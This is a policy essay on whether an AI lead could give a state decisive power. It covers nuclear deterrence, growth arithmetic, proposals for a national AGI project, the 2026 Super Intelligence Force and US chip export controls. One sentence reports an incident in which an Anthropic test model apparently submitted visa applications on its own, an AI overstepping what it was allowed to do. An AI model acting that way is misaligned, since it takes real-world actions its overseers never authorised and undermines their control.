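Fearon's countermeasures would probably protect a state that had years to adopt them, but a very fast takeoff might not leave that much time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If superintelligence compressed decades of weapons research into a year or two, a rival working at this pace would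 adopt the countermeasures too late.

But the attacker has to build things too. It needs huge numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, and Fearon points out that even a brilliant design depends on factories, supply chains and thousands of small decisions about how a military will use it. The defender's cheapest measures are faster, since a government can put up netting, build decoys and keep more submarines at sea while its rival is still preparing to launch satellites. The attacker would benefit most from speed if it had automated its factories as well as its research, or if it found a way to win by hacking alone. Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff could change her conclusion.

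Some of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states which fear losing their weapons to a first strike will move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that governments' beliefs about AI progress affect the risks they will take to bring AI into their nuclear forces. A lead in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

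Fearon seems right that a disarming strike on Russia, or on China if it maintains its forces well, would be a terrible gamble for a state with a lead of only a few months. His argument is weaker for a state that keeps its lead for many years and can manufacture almost anything cheaply.

Dominance below the nuclear level is easier to reach and could matter a lot. Fearon expects better AI to help a state take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or territory that a nuclear opponent does not consider vital. His example is China disabling American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. On balance, though, he expects AI to favour defenders, because troops have to expose themselves when they advance.

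### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing much faster than everyone else. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, after ten years the first is (1.30 ÷ 1.03)¹⁰, or about ten times, as large as the second. If the slower economy also reaches 30% after two years, the first stays only (1.30 ÷ 1.03)², or about 1.6 times, as large. The result depends far more on how long the leader's growth advantage lasts than on how fast the leader grows at first.

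Outgrowing the rest of the world combined would take longer. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If its economy grew 30% a year and everyone else's grew 3%, it would match the rest of the world's output in just under five years and produce ten times as much in about 15.

No large economy has ever grown at 30% a year for long. China managed about 14% in 2007, its best recent year. But Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if companies keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes about seven times larger over a century. Growing that much in a decade would take about 22% a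 year, so the 30% in the example is only somewhat more than their forecast might imply.

Forethought's researchers also consider feedback loops beyond AI software. AI could design better chips and help build the factories that make them. Both would add to the supply of AI workers, who could then speed up the next round of improvements. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe AI chips as a possible currency of economic power, because a country with more chips could run more AI workers. By that measure, the United States' lead in compute would be worth more than its lead in models.

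If growth keeps accelerating, a follower that reaches the same growth rates as the leader, but later, will still fall further behind in economic size, at least until growth runs into physical limits. Suppose the follower goes through the same stages two years after the leader. When the leader has been growing at 30% a year for two years, its economy is 1.7 times the size of the follower's. When it has been doubling every year for two years, its economy is four times the size.

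These limits may come early. Power stations and mines take time to build, and many services involve people who change their habits slowly, so laboratory research can advance much faster than the economy grows. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But they also cite sceptics who think procurement and production would slow everything down.

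A much larger economy also doesn't guarantee that a state gets its way. The United States could afford to spend ten dollars on missile defence for every dollar Russia spent on missiles, yet it has no shield against a Russian attack. An even bigger advantage might change this, because a state whose economy was 100 times the size of its rival's could build defences that would be absurdly wasteful today. Economic growth therefore matters to nuclear deterrence mainly if the lead lasts long enough to fund military efforts to overcome it.

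### Ding on spreading a technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries become great powers by spreading important technologies across many industries, rather than by inventing them first. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that eventually affect most of the economy. Spreading one takes decades, he argues, and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers who know how to use it.

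Ding's best example is the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany was ahead in chemistry, one of the most advanced industries of the time, and had the stronger universities. But American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts much more widely, and American colleges trained many more mechanical engineers to work with them. The United States became the leading economic power. If AGI follows this pattern, a country that reaches it six months after a rival but adopts it more widely could come out ahead. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, which would favour the United States whichever country reaches AGI first.

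Aschenbrenner could reply that AGI is different because it can carry out its own adoption. A factory owner in 1890 needed a trained engineer to reorganise the plant, whereas a firm with AGI could ask the AGI to do it. This is a strong objection to the claim that adoption takes decades, but it is less convincing where adoption depends on regulators, managers' trust or new equipment, which differ between countries. Ding's history also concerns inventions that rivals could copy. A state that kept its best AI to itself and used it mainly for weapons research would need to spread it through only a small part of the economy.

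### Hacking, persuasion and the supply of AI

Influence might look like a way around nuclear deterrence, since a government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a propaganda campaign or a software contract. An undated OpenAI paper on AI and statecraft identifies capabilities that could help, such as planning in complex strategic competition and understanding events as they happen. A government with much better AI than its rivals might negotiate better and know more about their intentions.

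Hendrycks and colleagues' strongest example is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. But a country that lost power and water might well treat this as an attack on its vital interests, in which case nuclear deterrence would still apply. Quieter hacking avoids this danger but can't achieve as much. If one side alone could find every intrusion into its own systems and disable the enemy's systems, Fearon thinks its conventional attacks could become much more effective, at least for a while, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides can hack each other's systems, he expects both to become less confident that any complicated operation will work, which might discourage war.

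Persuasion is harder to limit. Fearon worries that AI will help run campaigns that destroy people's trust in governments and in each other. He expects individuals and small groups to have this power too, which would make it more a source of disorder than a means for one state to control the rest. He admits a gap in his argument, which is that he is not sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Nobody has shown that AI can do this to a chosen leader, let alone to every official whose cooperation a nuclear launch requires.

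Supplying AI to other countries is a more ordinary source of power. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and army on another country's AI would suffer if the supplier cut it off, and would probably hesitate to oppose the supplier. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States use this kind of advantage to make a deal. Once it was clear that the United States would win the race, it would offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, if they accepted rules against the spread of superintelligence.

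A supplier's leverage depends on how bad the alternatives are. If other developers offer open-weight models only four to eight months behind the frontier, as they did in 2026, most customers can switch without losing much. They would have far less choice if the leader's AI became many times more capable than anything else. Even then, a nuclear-armed rival could refuse the leader's AI and accept being poorer, as North Korea has done with most foreign trade. Such influence probably works best on allies and small states, and although it matters a great deal to them, it falls short of world domination.

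### What the American atomic monopoly bought

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. This is the closest historical case to a single state having a decisive technology, and the monopoly lasted far longer than any current estimate of the lead in AI.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons gave the United States less power over other states than one might expect. Japan surrendered days after the atomic bombings, though the Soviet declaration of war in the same week also played a part. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and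 in June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States and Britain responded by flying in food and coal for about 15 months. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but historians can't be sure that Stalin was planning one.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and around 50 two years later. These could have killed an enormous number of people but might not have defeated the Soviet army, which could have overrun much of Europe. American leaders also didn't want to use them. As Hendrycks and colleagues recall, even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, but President Truman never ordered any.

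The comparison may underestimate superintelligence. An atomic bomb can't design a better bomb or run a factory, and it gave the United States no way to disarm the Soviet Union without mass killing. A state that could disable its rival's weapons with few deaths would have less reason to hold back than Truman did. It would also have to recognise its opportunity and act before its lead ran out, which is difficult when nobody knows how close the rival is. The CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, almost four years after the Soviet Union tested one.

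## A national AGI project: from the 2024 Manhattan Project proposal to the Super Intelligence Force

A government that expects AGI to bring lasting power over other states may not want to leave the work to private companies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, proposed a government effort on 19 November 2024. Its annual report made 32 recommendations, according to SpaceNews. The first asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942, built the first atomic bombs in three years.

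The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, and restated that definition in March 2026. In 2024 it also said that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It therefore assumed the step from AGI to superintelligence that Aschenbrenner had defended in a whole essay.

### Multiyear contracts and the DX rating

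The Commission proposed two instruments, as MeriTalk reported: long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for AI.

Congress usually provides money one year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government could lose its customer in the next budget. Under a multiyear contract, the government commits to buying for several years and usually owes a cancellation charge if it backs out, so the company can borrow against the contract. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign such contracts at the pace and scale needed for American leadership in AGI.

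The priority rating comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. The two ratings are DO and DX. A supplier generally has to accept a rated order. If it can't meet all its delivery dates, it must fill DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before unrated ones. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

Suppose a company building a data centre under a DX-rated contract needs electrical transformers, and the manufacturer has a two-year backlog. The manufacturer has to move the order forward as far as the delivery date requires, even if a power company has waited longer. Its order for the steel to make those transformers also carries the DX rating. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates used the rating to speed up production of mine-resistant trucks for the war in Iraq.

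The DX rating changes who gets a transformer first, but it doesn't produce more transformers, so other customers wait longer. It also works best when few programmes have it. If every American AI company had DX-rated orders, a supplier that couldn't fill them all on time would have to prioritise them by delivery date, and the rating would give no company an advantage over the others. Most advanced AI chips also come from factories in Taiwan, which an American rating doesn't bind.

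A DX rating also does not replace a building permit. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, called energy infrastructure a major bottleneck for training large models, and ThePrint reported that he suggested the government could help by streamlining permits for data centres. Faster permits would probably help some projects more than a DX rating would.

American AI companies need other things more than money. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, and in its most expensive year it took about 0.4% of US economic output. The same share today would be roughly $120 billion, less than half of the $285.9 billion in private American AI investment that Stanford's AI Index reports. A national project would have to offer something that investors can't, such as faster permits, better protection against spies or the authority to make rival companies work together.

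### Whether the Commission had evidence of a Chinese race

Critics called the Commission's evidence thin on the day it published the report. China was investing heavily in AI, but that didn't show that its government was racing to build AGI.

In its defence, the Commission pointed to Beijing's investments in civilian and military AI and warned that AGI could change the global balance of power. Helberg argued from history that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift that balance. These are reasons to take Chinese AI seriously, but they don't answer the criticism. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, so he wasn't a neutral judge of how much the government should spend.

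The Commission could have made the stronger argument that, if AGI is decisive, a government that waits for proof of a Chinese programme may start too late, especially if the programme is secret. This argument depends less on the quality of the evidence, but it would justify an American race whatever China was doing. If China reasons the same way, each government will treat the other's precautions as evidence of a rival programme.

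The Commission gave AGI much less attention the following year. The top recommendation of the 28 in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) was a new body for economic statecraft, according to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. None of the report's 12 chapters or the year's six hearings had AI in the title. The introduction mentions AI alongside quantum computing as an "over-the-horizon" technology that could help China's military and intelligence services.

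The Commission returned to AI in 2026, but with a different emphasis. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on how China turns data into an economic and military asset, and another on its attempt to control everything AI needs, from chips to model weights. The report makes 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as its main themes. Mike Kuiken, the Commission's vice chair, had said in August that its most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Reuters.

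A Commission working paper from March 2026 helps explain the change. It argues that Chinese factories produce data as they use AI, which helps China build better industrial AI. Open-weight models reduce the compute that factories need, so this can continue even if export controls limit China's training compute. On this view, the United States could win a race to AGI and still fall behind in manufacturing and robotics. This argument is closer to Ding's theory that the spread of a technology matters more than who invents it.

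### How the idea of a race reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year, China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, the Commission proposed an American project under the same name.

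Technology companies soon also cited the race to argue against regulation and for more military spending. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed the Pentagon to spend more. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

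At this stage the fear was mostly about AI in general. Transformer dates the focus on AGI to after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when Biden administration officials adopted the main premises of the race argument. Research organisations such as RAND and CSET helped spread these premises, and some of their former staff worked in the White House. Aschenbrenner's essays brought the argument to a much larger audience in 2024, a few months before the Commission's report.

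The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded after his commission closed, sent the incoming president a more detailed plan in January 2025. The project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* recommends several "moonshot" programmes at once. The project argues that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did, so the country can make more than one attempt.

The memo proposes a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits and construction would be faster. A general would run it under the president's AI adviser, much as a general helped run Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid vaccine programme. A committee of scientists and technologists, like the one that started American work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940, would steer the programmes for six months. A national infrastructure bank would offer cheap loans and loan guarantees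 and buy stakes in projects. The memo also calls for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries turn against the United States.

Unlike the Commission, the memo names two Chinese programmes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, both of which openly aim for AGI. Their stated aims are evidence of ambition, but not of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer notes that the head of the second institute doubts that scaling up language models will lead to AGI and thinks an AGI will need to interact with the physical world, so his institute is not following OpenAI's approach.

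The memo also compares AGI to electrification, as the next general-purpose technology to drive whole economies. That is a good reason to want factories, hospitals and government departments to use AGI, but a weaker one for a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, since electrification took decades and benefited many countries.

Two months after the memo, Schmidt himself argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, warned that rivals would be unlikely to accept an American bid for dominance and might sabotage it.

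Many people who promoted the race stood to gain from it, but this doesn't make their argument false. The industry's interests also conflict. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology. Both companies appeal to American leadership, so accepting that there is a race does little to determine what a government should do.

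### Contracts, a consortium or a single project

The Manhattan Project relied heavily on private companies, though its name now suggests a single secret government laboratory. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The Army owned the sites and decided what they would make. A national AGI project could keep the AI companies separate, bring them into a consortium or merge them.

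| | Compute | Security | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with separate labs | Each lab keeps its own, though the state can help it build faster | Depends on each lab and the terms of its contract | The state relies on companies that can refuse |
| Public-private consortium | Members share some of it | Common rules, but staff from many companies have access | Members hold back their best ideas |
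| Single project | One team can use all of it | Strictest, but one theft could expose everything | A few people control the most capable AI |

Contracts are the easiest to arrange, and they let several companies try different methods. But the companies duplicate some of each other's work and are under pressure to release their models before their competitors do. The government can ask for better security, but a company that sells a product to millions of people can't operate like a weapons laboratory.

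Sematech is a precedent for a consortium. Fourteen American chip companies founded it in 1987, and the Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year. It focused on manufacturing tools and methods that all the members needed, while they kept competing on chips. AI companies could similarly share work on security, safety tests or data centres. They would be much less willing to share the training methods that make one model better than another, and those are what a race to AGI would need.

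A single project could put more compute behind one model than separate companies could. Suppose three companies with equal compute merged and used all of it to train one model. By the conversion Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, so tripling it would add about seven. The best score rose 3.5 points in the three months between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. At that pace, the gain from merging would be equal to about six months of progress.

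A six-month gain would be substantial, since the current American lead over China is about that long. But the gain would come only once, and the merged project would lose some of it if moving staff, combining software and deciding who was in charge took several months. The project could free more compute by not serving customers, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for new chips.

Centralisation would make security easier in some ways. A project could move its researchers to one guarded site, check their backgrounds and cut its computers off from the internet. Aschenbrenner expected the government to do something like this by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no startup could protect superintelligence from foreign spies. The Manhattan Project also had guarded sites and background checks, but the Soviet Union still got detailed information about the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs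 and other spies at Los Alamos. A spy in a single AGI project could take the combined work of every lab that joined it.

The loss of competition could also hurt the project. If a merged project chose the wrong approach, no other American lab would be there to try a better one. A government can reduce this risk by funding rival teams inside the project, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. But the teams are harder to keep independent when one director sets their budgets.

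The most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. If superintelligence is as powerful as the race argument assumes, whoever directs the project could use it against political opponents at home as well as foreign rivals. Secrecy would make misuse harder for Congress, the courts and the press to discover, and no independent lab would have comparable AI to help resist it.

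A supporter of centralisation could reply that private labs already concentrate power in the hands of unelected executives, while a president at least has to answer to Congress and voters. This is a fair criticism of leaving everything to the companies, but it supports public oversight of several labs as much as it supports merging them. A merger looks like a poor trade for a lead of about six months, unless the other labs are so insecure that China can steal the result.

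### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration kept the language of a race but did not adopt the Commission's plan. The White House published "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025 (Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). Its preamble calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (Washington Examiner, *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*). But under the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the private sector is responsible for innovation, and the government is to remove regulations that get in the way.

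Some officials also defined winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said it meant the world running on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. If AGI is far away, a government has little reason to build it in a crash programme and more reason to sell the AI it already has.

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It tells the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and 17 national laboratories in one platform, where researchers will train scientific models and build AI agents to test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The order gave the department 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem.

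Like the Manhattan Project, Genesis uses national laboratories and partners with private companies. But it aims to speed up research on subjects such as nuclear energy, materials and biotechnology, not to build AGI. The order couldn't provide new money, which only Congress can provide. If Genesis works, it might help the United States turn AI into scientific and economic strength.

Congress addressed AGI more directly, but only by ordering a study. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must examine how AGI might develop, what rivals are doing and how the military should adopt and control such systems, and report by the end of January 2027. This is a modest measure, but planning for AGI takes few resources and would be useful even if the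 race argument were wrong.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 tested how much control the government has over a lab it doesn't own. In 2025 the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

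Hegseth threatened either to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which would push defence contractors to stop using Claude, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential to national security.

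When Anthropic still refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

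The government could punish Anthropic much more easily than command it. It never tested in court whether the Defense Production Act, written for orders of steel and machinery, could make a company supply an AI model without its usual restrictions. It also had less need to compel Anthropic, since other labs were willing to sell. Competition therefore let Anthropic refuse but limited what its refusal could achieve. In a single national project, a similar objection would have to come from the project's own employees or officials, who could lose their jobs and would find it harder than a company would to go to the press or the courts.

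### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead in AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* explains that an executive order of 29 September had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, and that the new term keeps the old legal definition for now. The Force therefore covers AI in general, and is less like the Commission's proposal than its name suggests.

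Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Hegseth, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

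The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to deliver its report (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is due around 12 February 2027. It has to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the risks of AI and of too much regulation. At its first meeting the Force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of AI models.

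Much of the Super Intelligence Force's early work concerns accidents and security breaches at AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, and Michael is to build a system for these reports. The charter also includes the question of whether the law should require them. The first meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules, however, so for now the Force relies on existing powers and the companies' cooperation.

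Clayton accepts an important part of the race argument. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, as reported in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) describes outpacing China as a higher priority for Trump than public worries about AI. But the White House hasn't announced a budget, laboratory or computing cluster for the Force. Even the short-term committee in the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo would have had its own resources and several large programmes to direct.

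The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate investigations of AI crimes, including misuse by foreign states, and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. AI companies have met officials to discuss the White House accord, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they want the accord's independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

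Some Democrats doubt that the Force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The Commission had asked Congress for money and contracts that would bind the government for years, whereas a later president could dissolve the Force without asking Congress.

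## Chip export controls and the remote-access rule of November 2026

The US government has limited control over its AI companies but much more over who can buy American chips. Its main way of slowing China down is export controls, which require a licence before listed goods or technology can go to certain countries or users.

Chips suit export controls because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and they are physical objects that inspectors can count. The best ones also come from a few companies in the United States and friendly countries. Nvidia and AMD design them in California, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. American law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software, which almost every advanced factory uses, so the US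 government can control chips that never enter the United States.

According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, one aim of the first chip export controls was to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries. The analysis explains that the controls cover civilian companies because China's policy is to make its best commercial AI available to its army, so controls on the army alone would achieve little.

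### From the 2022 controls to case-by-case licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two mistakes in the rule. Developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and manufacturers could get under the data-speed limit by understating the speed of the links between chips or making it adjustable. Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 chip with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

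BIS closed this gap a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing speed per unit of area. BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were using intermediaries. The new limits took effect on 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

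In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes the rule's country tiers, which placed eighteen close partners at the top and would have capped chip imports for many other countries. The rule would also have required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

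The United States changed its own policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits, and in July it allowed sales again. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which computes more than six times as fast as the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. According to the Federal Register (2026), a product's total shipments to China cannot exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

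Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

### Renting chips in third countries

While these decisions went back and forth, Chinese companies could still rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives an early example: iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips. The practice grew quickly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

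BIS released the remote-access rule in mid-November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Unusually, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

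The rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports advanced chips or servers to a data centre in any foreign country now needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries.

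Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The supplier needs a licence to ship the chips, but wouldn't need one if the data centre planned to serve only Japanese customers. If the data centre later decides to rent 1,000 of the chips to the Chinese developer after all, it first needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing them. The rule also applies if a Japanese company rents the chips to train a model for the Chinese developer, because indirect access counts.

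According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask the data centres they supply whether Chinese companies or owners are behind any of their customers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. The one notable exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, and it requires a report to BIS.

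BIS also added a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for any purpose, because it considers the risk of smuggling from these countries too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

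Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. The United States therefore replaced a plan to ration chips across most of the world with one that mostly restricts particular customers and uses.

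### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The licence requirement for data centres applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The January 2026 rule, which Gomsa (2026) reproduces, gives the example of a chip with a TPP of 4,800. Such a chip might do 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

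An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so 758 H100s together exceed the limit. By National Law Review's count, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips also exceed it, as do five racks of 72 B200s each.

To find how much training this allows, divide the limit by 16. That gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is

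7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about nine times as large. The table uses Epoch's training compute estimates to show how long several models would take to train at the limit.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 19 months |
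| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

These times could be shorter with 8-bit arithmetic, which allows twice as many operations for the same TPP. But DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit arithmetic and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would still take 757 chips about five months.

Under the remote-access rule, a Chinese developer can't train a frontier model on chips it rents at a single foreign data centre unless the data centre has a licence. Without a licence, it could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, which was within months of the American frontier in 2025. Being able to train such a model will be worth less as frontier models use more compute.

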